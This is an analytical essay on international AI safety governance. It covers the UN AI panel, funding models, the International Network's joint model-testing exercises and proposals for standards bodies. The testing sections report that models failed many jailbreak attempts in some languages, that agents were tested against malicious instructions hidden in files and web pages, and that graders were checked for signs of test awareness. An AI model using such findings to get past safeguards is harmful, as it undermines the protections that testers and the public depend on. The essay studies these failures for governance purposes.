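The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who first met in March 2026. They review existing research instead of doing their own, and they are to report every year, with shorter briefs in between. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts this schedule with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six to seven years, partly because governments review drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel released a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future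 of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report covered human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

The panel has no scale of contributions like the one for peacekeeping. Its founding resolution asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, drawing on UN bodies that already work on AI. Governments therefore pay for it mainly through the budgets of those bodies, which compete for shrinking donations. This funding is unreliable because members are also behind on their payments to the UN itself. At the start of December 2025, they owed $1.586 billion to the regular budget, and the smaller 2026 budget cut 2,900 posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

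The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It focuses on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses, and ways to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, about 100 experts contribute, and around 30 countries have nominated members of an advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat, so one government pays much of the cost of organising the report.

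The two assessments are only partly additive. Suppose one report covers 80% of the important evidence and another covers 60%. If the second report's coverage is independent of the first's, together they cover

1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92

of it, so the second adds only 12 percentage points. It would add up to 20 if its authors concentrated on what the first had missed, such as research in other languages or harms in countries that publish little about AI. The two existing reports already differ somewhat in emphasis, and their authors could agree to divide the subject more deliberately.

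This supports treating assessment as closer to best-shot than summation. One willing government was enough to start the Safety Report, and writing such a report costs little compared with testing models. The reason to share its cost is to give it steady funding and make more governments trust it, which is the only way in which participation adds up.

But those who pay may also want influence. When governments negotiated the UN panel, developing countries wanted a formal way for states to guide it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Assessed dues protect independence better than gifts because no single donor chooses how much to give each year, but this protection is weaker if one member owes a quarter of the budget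 and often pays late.

### Does sharing the cost dilute responsibility?

A few firms and states create most of the risk from advanced AI, so splitting the cost among 190 countries can seem unfair to those that create little of the risk. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which keep it clear who is responsible at each level. Nuclear safety developed this way. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to reforms in the United States before it influenced international standards.

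The danger is greater if a payment comes to replace a duty. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they treated it as the price of extra care. An AI company that has paid its share of a testing fund might similarly feel that it has done enough. Companies may not respond as parents did, but the risk is a good reason to keep the charge separate from the legal duty to make a model safe.

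Supporters of shared funding can reply that countries need not pay equal shares. The permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge, and the Multilateral Fund charges the countries that had used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments can also charge firms directly. Under the treaties on oil spills, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into an international compensation fund according to the amount they receive. An AI fund could similarly charge companies with large data centres. A levy of 0.1% on the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta forecast for 2026 would raise over $300 million, three times the budget in the example.

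A charge on computing power is still a crude measure of responsibility, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size, and neither has much reason to improve. Governments could add a second charge that depends on conduct, by making each developer pay for tests of its own models and repeat tests when a model fails. The shared fund would then pay for work that no single developer makes necessary, such as designing better tests or assessing models whose makers refuse to cooperate.

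Charging the leaders more also makes a fund more dependent on them. Under the mixed rule above, the leading power pays almost half the budget and could cripple the programme by leaving. The UN limits this danger by capping any member's share of its regular budget at 22%. In the example, the same cap would cut the leading power's bill by more than half, and the other four would have to pay another $26.5 million.

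## What does the network of AI safety institutes supply?

Ten governments already share some of the work of testing AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links their AI safety institutes but has no common budget. The Network is best at getting testers to agree on methods, and it adds somewhat to the amount of testing. It can do little about a developer with weak safeguards, because it has no power over developers.

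### Origins and a new name

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Germany and Italy also signed and could have become members, but that September the United States announced that Kenya would be the last initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

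The American institute chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. A 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, lists four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to interpreting tests, and wider inclusion and information sharing.

The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AISI had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name, and the American institute had dropped "Safety" when it became CAISI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that in May 2026 NIST also removed the word from the name of its consortium of outside organisations,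 which now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption. The Network's new name fairly describes its members' joint work, which had mostly been measurement.

The Network has very little formal structure. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as a gathering of separate bodies with no set procedures for admitting members or making decisions. The paper proposed a small secretariat, joint funding and several tiers of membership, none of which the members' later announcements mention. Britain has served as Network Coordinator since December 2025, so one government does much of the organising.

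At the launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images that people use for fraud or abuse. The total included $3.8 million from the US aid agency USAID, $1.42 million a year from Australia, $1.8 million a year from South Korea and $4.25 million from private funders. Each government spent its money through its own agencies instead of pooling it. USAID's money was meant to help its partner countries use AI safely, but the US government closed the agency in 2025.

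### The pilot test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. They chose old and fairly easy tests because they wanted to compare their testing methods, not to learn about the model.

On a set of school maths problems, a model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams then shared their code and logs. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different rules for picking out its final answer. After the teams fixed these differences, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

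A reading test of the same model produced a larger spread, from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions.

When three institutes tested the same model, they learned little about it that a single test would have missed. But they found differences in their methods that nobody would have noticed if each institute had tested a different model.

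### Ten languages

Members divided the work in the second exercise, in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests. Other members helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff knew, while Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese. The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

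Human judges found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Both models were usually a little safer in English. They did worst on jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

The members also had a third AI model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, most often because it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

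The judges also needed to know local law. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not test for misuse in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

### Fraud, leaks and hacking

Members presented the third exercise in Vancouver in July 2025. It tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led tests of hacking.

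*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and leak tests, one model acted safely in an average of 46% of tasks and the other in 23%. Both rates were far below those in the earlier conversations, though the models and tasks were different. Automated graders also did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader.

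A safe result did not always mean that a model had good safeguards. Both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspects that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe in that language as their skills improve.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models through 119 exercises, usually ten times each, while changing one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States did not take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of one set of exercises.

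Several results could save later testers money. Doubling a model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) hardly raised its success rate, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce uncertainty. However, more capable models may make better use of a higher token limit.

The testers also found possible faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An institute that looked only at the final scores would have attributed the failures to the models.

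Members can also work in pairs. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, January 2026) reports on a separate test of whether agents leak data during routine office tasks.

### The first best-practice document

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, including that testers should state their purpose in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They completed their first full guide around a meeting in Seoul that July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms, and deals with existing tests that software can grade. Its advice runs roughly as follows:

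1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a test that is neither too easy nor too hard, and check whether the model may have seen the questions in training.
3. Fix the rules for prompts, settings and scoring.
4. Adjust the prompts to bring out the model's abilities, using different questions from those that will produce the final score.
5. Start with small runs, keep full records, and read them for errors, cheating and signs that the model knows it is being tested.

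Under the third step, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Two institutes could therefore follow the guide and still get scores as far apart as those in the pilot's reading test. The guide recommends that they record and explain their choices so that a reader can see where the gap came from.

For the fourth step, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. A 100-question test might leave 25 for the final score. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, that score would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, too wide to separate most rival models. With 250 of 1,000 questions held back, the margin falls to about 6 points. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of questions held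 back matters more than their share of the test.

The guide omits most of what a government would need to decide whether a model is dangerous. It does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards against attack, test agents, measure how a model tends to behave, or find out whether a model helps people do things they could not do before. The members had tested agents together a year earlier, and they plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

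Even for simple tests, the members have not settled whether versions that use less computing power are good practice, or how to detect that a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention it. They also disagree about how flexible a standard report form should be. In separate posts, France's institute advises testers with little money to start with light tests and ask which decision the results will inform, Canada's recommends publishing as much as possible except details that would help with misuse, and Singapore's explains how to test a whole product instead of the model alone.

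Outside organisations have begun to use the joint work. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, linked to the results of the ten-language exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*.

### What type of good is each activity?

The Network's activities belong to four types.

| Activity | Type | What the Network adds |
|---|---|---|
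| Splitting tests across languages | Summation | Members cover languages their staff know |
| Agreeing on methods | Coordination | Institutes can compare results and find errors |
| Helping newer institutes | Weakest-link | Shared guides, tools and practice, but no common fund |
| Leading research by one institute | Best-shot | A way for others to learn of it and use it |

Each language the institutes test adds to shared knowledge, but protection is a weakest-link good because a criminal can translate a request into the least protected language. If a model resists 90% of jailbreaks in nine languages and 50% in the tenth, the criminal will use the tenth. After the institutes find that gap, only the developer can close it.

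Agreeing on common methods suits a body without enforcement powers, because an institute that uses them can compare its results with everyone else's and so has little reason to cheat. Giving up its own tools would still be a burden, but members have so far avoided this by accepting both Inspect, Britain's testing software, and Moonshot, Singapore's.

Helping newer institutes is weakest-link work only if nobody else can do their job. If each institute is the only check on developers in its own country, a dangerous model can go undetected wherever the institute is weakest. But if any institute can test any model, the strongest can do the testing for the rest, and a weak institute in a country without an advanced developer puts the others at little risk. Help should therefore go first to institutes in countries with developers that no other institute can reach, or with languages in which no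 other institute can evaluate models.

A single institute can supply research for everybody by sharing its work. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is free, and the network's third testing exercise also used a British statistical method to work out which settings affect a model's success. Britain's Alignment Project supplies alignment research in the same way.

### The strongest and weakest members

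Members' budgets differ greatly. Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly a twelfth of Britain's annual amount. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024, though a joint taskforce also gives the institute access to experts in the defence, energy, intelligence and health agencies. Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute, but it wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise.

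Members' unequal access to models may matter more. By 2024 UK AISI had tested several models before release, through arrangements with leading developers, and had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. All but one of the main models in the Network's joint exercises were open-weight, so members could test them without anyone's permission. A member without a developer agreement can study open-weight models but may learn about the leading ones only after release.

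Sharing results would narrow the gap, but Adan and colleagues see two obstacles. A company may refuse to let an institute test its model if it expects nine other governments to see the results, and governments may keep findings about cyberattacks secret for national security reasons. Members can share methods and software much more easily, which helps explain why they have concentrated on those.

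Even the strongest members mostly depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models before release, but that companies can decline to take part. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

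Private evaluators may soon have better access than most members of the network. By September 2026, several leading AI companies had called for placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which these evaluators would control what they publish, do no other significant business with the companies, and never accept payment that depends on their findings. Government institutes can meet these conditions fairly easily. But if access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it from a government institute as well as from a private evaluator.

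### What the Network lacks

The Network cannot inspect a developer, delay a release or penalise a member. If an institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer and its own government, and perhaps publish a warning. This can help a developer that did not know about the flaw or wants advice on fixing it. But a developer that knows about the flaw and does not want to pay to fix it can ignore the institute unless a government steps in.

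China is the most important country outside the Network because of its open-weight models. Members can test these models after release, as the American and British institutes did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone can download them. Testing them before release would require cooperation from Chinese developers or their government.

Because the United States and its allies may not want to share information with the Chinese government, Adan and colleagues suggest admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers, who would join some projects without a vote. The members would give up little if these projects dealt with test methods, since the Network already publishes its guide. The projects would also give both sides a common way to describe what they find. Adan and colleagues name the United Arab Emirates as another non-member whose developers are close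 behind the leading ones.

### Marginal, or a sensible first stage?

The Network's record gives some support to the view that it is marginal. It took 20 months from its first meeting to produce a guide to the simplest kind of test, and it still has the ten members it started with. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is missing from the participant lists of two of the three joint exercises. It is still a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the February 2026 points of agreement as a US government announcement. But the exercises would be more useful if the United States took part regularly.

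Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI changes too quickly and raises too many different problems for one central body, and that coalitions should start small and grow outwards from a core. Experts from ten governments can compare code without negotiating a treaty first. The laboratory experiments on staged growth also support starting small, provided that newcomers know the group's record, which they could learn from the Network's published reports.

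The right core depends on the task, though. Kerry and colleagues give the example of limits on military AI, where they think broad agreement is impossible unless the United States and China agree first. The same is probably true of restraint in training. A club without China can work out how to measure a model's abilities, but it cannot be the core of an agreement to limit them.

The small technical club is therefore a sensible first stage for measurement, but its members have yet to begin a second, in which they could publish rules for admitting new members and start to accept one another's results. If each of the ten institutes could test six models a year, they would cover up to 60 models by dividing the work, but only six if they all tested the same ones. In practice the total would be lower than 60, because the weaker institutes could test fewer models and the most dangerous models would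 deserve a second test. But no government will rely on another's test until it trusts the method, so the institutes must first do the slow work of finding out why three of them got different scores on the same maths problems.

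## Should one body do all this work, or several?

Several linked bodies would suit AI safety better than one, because its components need different members, voting rules and levels of secrecy. But separate bodies can contradict one another, and a reluctant state can join whichever has the easiest rules.

### Different members, money and secrets

The table shows what an institution would need in order to supply each type of good.

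| | Weakest-link | Best-shot | Summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Everyone whose failure could harm the others | A few who can do the work or pay for it | All who benefit |
| Decisions | One precise minimum that binds every member | Directors choose projects, and a majority can approve them | Members vote on a budget and a scale of payments |
| Money | Those who gain most help the weakest | A large fund, fixed for years | Regular dues |
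| Secrecy | Members see one another's inspection results | A small staff guards models and dangerous findings | Most results are public |

The sharpest conflict is over membership. An agreement on safeguards must include China because of its open-weight models. A research centre that held leading American models would probably have to exclude China, because developers would not hand over weights that a rival government might copy. A body with a single list of members would have to give up either safeguards on Chinese models or access to American ones.

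Inspectors also need to be independent of the people they inspect. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety. An AI organisation that both trained its own leading models and certified models as safe would have a similar conflict of interest.

Some tasks combine well. The IAEA's help with civilian nuclear technology gives states a reason to let its inspectors in, and the agency avoids a conflict of interest because it does not build power reactors.

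### What one body could do better

People who understand advanced AI are scarce, and separate bodies would compete to hire them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that taking part in many bodies is also expensive. A country with six officials working on AI could send all six to one organisation but only one to each of six, while a great power could send a full team to all six.

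A single body can also trade one issue against another. Suppose one state has the leading developers and another has none, and they are considering two measures. The table shows what each state would gain or lose.

| | Strict inspections | Shared access to safe models | Both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with leading developers | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| State without them | −3 | +5 | +2 |

A single body can negotiate two measures as a package that leaves two states better off, even when each state would reject one of the measures in separate negotiations. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, countries had to accept nearly all the agreements together, so those that wanted better markets for their farm goods and textiles also had to accept rules on intellectual property.

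Organisations do not have to merge for states to accept limits on AI in return for access to it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give more countries access to advanced systems. The Collaborative could reserve that access for states that had accepted limits on AI under a separate agreement.

The third argument for one body is that countries can't move an issue to a forum that suits them better. Cihon and colleagues recount how rich countries resisted dealing with intellectual property in a UN trade body sympathetic to poorer ones. The rich countries moved the subject to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over developing countries' protests. But changing forums can also rescue a stalled negotiation, as when supporters of a ban on landmines left the UN's slow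 talks and secured the Ottawa Treaty outside them.

The harm from having several bodies depends on the type of good. If one fund rejects an alignment project, the researchers can apply to another with little harm, and the second fund may back an idea that works. But if developers can choose who certifies their safeguards, the most lenient certifier sets the level of protection for everybody. Several bodies could still certify models if they all applied the same minimum standard.

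### What earlier treaties suggest

Cihon and colleagues find that political power and lower costs favour a central body, while slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of combining wide membership with strict rules count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either one body or several.

The WTO shows how much influence a central body can have. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules. Those rules could also hinder AI certification, which would rely on import bans that might conflict with them.

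Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members took almost three decades to agree to phase these down. AI bodies could conflict in a similar way if one spread powerful open models to help poor countries while another tried to keep the same abilities from criminals.

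A central body takes time to build, however. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If a single body fails, everything it was responsible for fails with it. A single body also gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts, though a powerful company or state can afford to lobby several.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork, but that a badly designed one could be worse because it would be hard to replace. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill the gaps between them. Their analysis covers AI governance as a whole, including autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on jobs. For safety alone, governments can choose which tasks to centralise. They have most reason to centralise the minimum standard for safeguards,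 where one gap can undo everyone's work, and least reason to centralise alignment research, where a variety of approaches helps.

### Which tasks can share an organisation?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that the Safety Project could merge with a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science. Safety researchers already have to review other people's work, and a commission could do research to fill gaps in the evidence. According to the paper, the Frontier AI Collaborative would also study safety, and with more money it could become a leading research centre. Neither of these combinations includes the Governance Organization, which would set standards.

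This fits the typology, because research and scientific assessment are both close to best-shot goods. Membership is again the obstacle, because the Commission would need experts from many regions to earn governments' trust, while the Project might have to restrict membership to protect developers' models. A combined organisation could let a small staff work with the models and a broader panel write the assessment. Merging research with the Collaborative would be riskier, because staff who had promised countries access to a model might be slow to report that it was dangerous.

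The plan for a *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) centralises much more. It would have one international facility develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and ban such work everywhere else. Only one set of weights would need guarding, and developers would not race each other. But the ban would work only if every capable state obeyed it, so the facility would depend on inspections and penalties in all of them. If the facility's managers made a serious mistake, no other laboratory would have the experience to correct it.

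*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes four separate institutions. National regulators would supervise companies, a treaty would limit the spread of dangerous AI, an agency would inspect individual projects, and the United States and its allies would develop advanced AI in partnership with companies. The paper notes that the IAEA's early inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A specialised agency can therefore start with a narrow job and expand if its members later agree to give it more power.

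### Why overlap is likely

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a "regime complex" will govern AI, rather than a single organisation. A regime complex is a set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others, as in climate policy. AI needs progress on several fronts at once, and the institutions working on each may need different members. Governments can also start with informal agreements where a treaty would take too long or prove impossible.

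Events since then fit the prediction. By December 2026 the Network, the UN's scientific panel, WAICO and the Paris Call all existed, and nobody was in charge of them all. But none of them can inspect a developer or penalise a state, so having several institutions has not filled the most important gap.

The Carnegie Endowment warns of such gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping. It recommends that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals on some issues, as Britain did when it invited China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Shared principles would help with contradictions, but they wouldn't stop a state from accepting the principles and then ignoring them.

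### Hassabis's combined proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed dividing the work among three bodies. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported an early version that drew on CERN and the UN's climate science panel. By April 2025 Hassabis was calling for a CERN-style centre for AGI research and an overseer like the IAEA, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). He has also suggested a wider political body, like a technical UN, through which many countries would help decide how to use the technology.

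This division matches the types well. The research centre would supply a best-shot good, and the overseer would deal with the weakest links. The political body would give a say to countries that could contribute little to either but would be affected by the results. The outline leaves open who would pay and who would help states that could not meet the overseer's standards.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis still favoured a research centre, an "international CERN equivalent for AI" where scientists would take the final steps to AGI together with philosophers, economists and others. Asked about a pause in development, he treated restraint as a weakest-link good. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that action by one company or country was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards.

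The latest detailed version is much narrower. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes an American standards body that would test the most capable models, wherever they came from. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew. Industry would provide most of the money.

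The essay does not mention CERN, the IAEA or the UN, though Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards. He may have narrowed the plan because he doubted governments would cooperate. In February 2025 he had said that global rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and pointed to the poor record on climate change, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

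Demis Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The firms it regulates fund it, but a government agency supervises it, and the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such an agency would depend less on companies but would probably take longer to set up.

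Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reported that in August he was using his move away from running Google DeepMind day to day to promote independent oversight. In September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were reportedly planning to set up the body themselves. Without a law behind it, such an authority would bind only the companies that chose to join.

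### Consensus rules in a research centre

Rules that suit one type of good can work badly for another. It is reasonable to ask every state to agree to a safety minimum that binds them all. But a research centre that needs every member's consent may spread its money too thinly to succeed.

Suppose seven states each pay 1 unit into a joint centre, a project needs at least 3 units, and each adequately funded project has a 30% chance of success. If every state can veto the budget, each may insist on getting its own unit back for a laboratory at home. Seven projects then receive 1 unit each, and all of them fail. If a director can instead back the two best projects with 3.5 units each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

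1 − 0.7² = 0.51

Because of the veto, the members lost a 51% chance of success. ITER came close to this when its members divided the manufacture of similar parts among their own industries. CERN's council, by contrast, takes most decisions by majority vote.

Wide agreement also takes time. Cihon and colleagues compare the 1947 trade talks, in which 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, with the Uruguay Round, in which 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later talks covered far more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. But if an AI centre took as long to negotiate, it would open more than seven years after talks began, and the leading models would have changed many times by then.

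### Voluntary pledges for a weakest-link good

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country set its own target and then reviews its progress. Negotiators chose this weak form partly so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice. Such pledges still help with a summation good like emissions cuts.

With a weakest-link good, the same approach can achieve nothing. Suppose five developers have safeguards at levels of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2. If the first four each pledge to improve by 1 and the fifth pledges nothing, the total rises from 32 to 36, but criminals can still use the model at 2. If those four units of effort had gone into the fifth developer's safeguards, the lowest level would have risen from 2 to 6.

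Pledges to meet one exact minimum worked well in laboratory experiments. Letting each party choose its own level, as the Paris Call does, is a mistake.

### One strong centre for the whole world

A third mistake is to expect one excellent centre to raise standards everywhere. An American standards body could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* likewise says it is unclear why China would follow an American body's standards.

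Stricter rules in one country could even give defenders less time to prepare. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about 93 days behind the best public closed models. If a 30-day review had delayed the closed models but not the open one, the gap would have been 63 days. Less time would have been lost if the open model had been developed by copying the closed ones, because it would have been delayed too. Developers could also avoid most of the lost time by giving trusted defenders access during the review.

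To raise the lowest standards, a strong centre therefore needs a partner that includes the weakest developers' governments.

### From one laboratory to every developer

Suppose researchers find a way to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, even after someone who has downloaded it tries to retrain it. The method would pass through six stages:

1. **Discovery.** A team with a grant from Britain's Alignment Project makes the method work on a small model. The team might keep it secret or charge a high price for it.
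2. **Full-scale trial.** A leading developer or a joint research centre tries it on a large model. The method might fail at that size, or nobody might pay for the trial. The developer might also abandon it if it made the model less useful.
3. **Independent testing.** Institutes in the Network try to remove the safeguard. They need to know how it works, but the developer may not trust ten governments with the details. They might also use different attacks and reach different conclusions.
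4. **A common minimum.** A body like the Governance Organization turns the results into a rule, such as refusing 99% of a set of dangerous requests after $10,000 worth of retraining. Delegates might argue for years or settle for a vague phrase that everyone can sign.
5. **Help with adoption.** A UN fund or WAICO sends code, computing credits and engineers to developers that cannot apply the method alone. Donors might wait for one another to pay, and WAICO might prefer to spend its money on spreading AI.
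6. **Enforcement.** National regulators test models before release, and a certification body audits the regulators. A government might pass the law without enforcing it, or a developer might publish a model before anyone had checked it.

No international body yet sets a binding minimum for AI safeguards or audits the regulators who would enforce one. Even if such bodies existed, the method would have to be handed over five times. If each handover had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance that all five did would be 59%. If each took six months, all five would take two and a half years.

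Merging some stages would help. One research centre could handle the discovery and the full-scale trial, and one standards body could set the minimum standard and help developers meet it. That would leave three handovers, with a 73% chance that all go well and a total delay of 18 months. The gain would be smaller if departments within an organisation also failed to share what they knew. The testers should stay separate from the research centre, since its staff would want their own method to pass.

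The bodies can save more time by overlapping their work. Standards staff could draft the rule while the institutes were still testing, and donors could set money aside before the rule was final. They would waste some work if the method failed, but that would probably be much less harmful than delaying a method that worked.

Researchers also need to be told when the safeguard fails. If somebody defeats it a year later, a regulator may find out first, while the people who could repair it work for another organisation. The regulator should therefore be required to warn the researchers, the testers and the standards body at the same time. Otherwise, developers could keep their certificates while using a method that no longer works.
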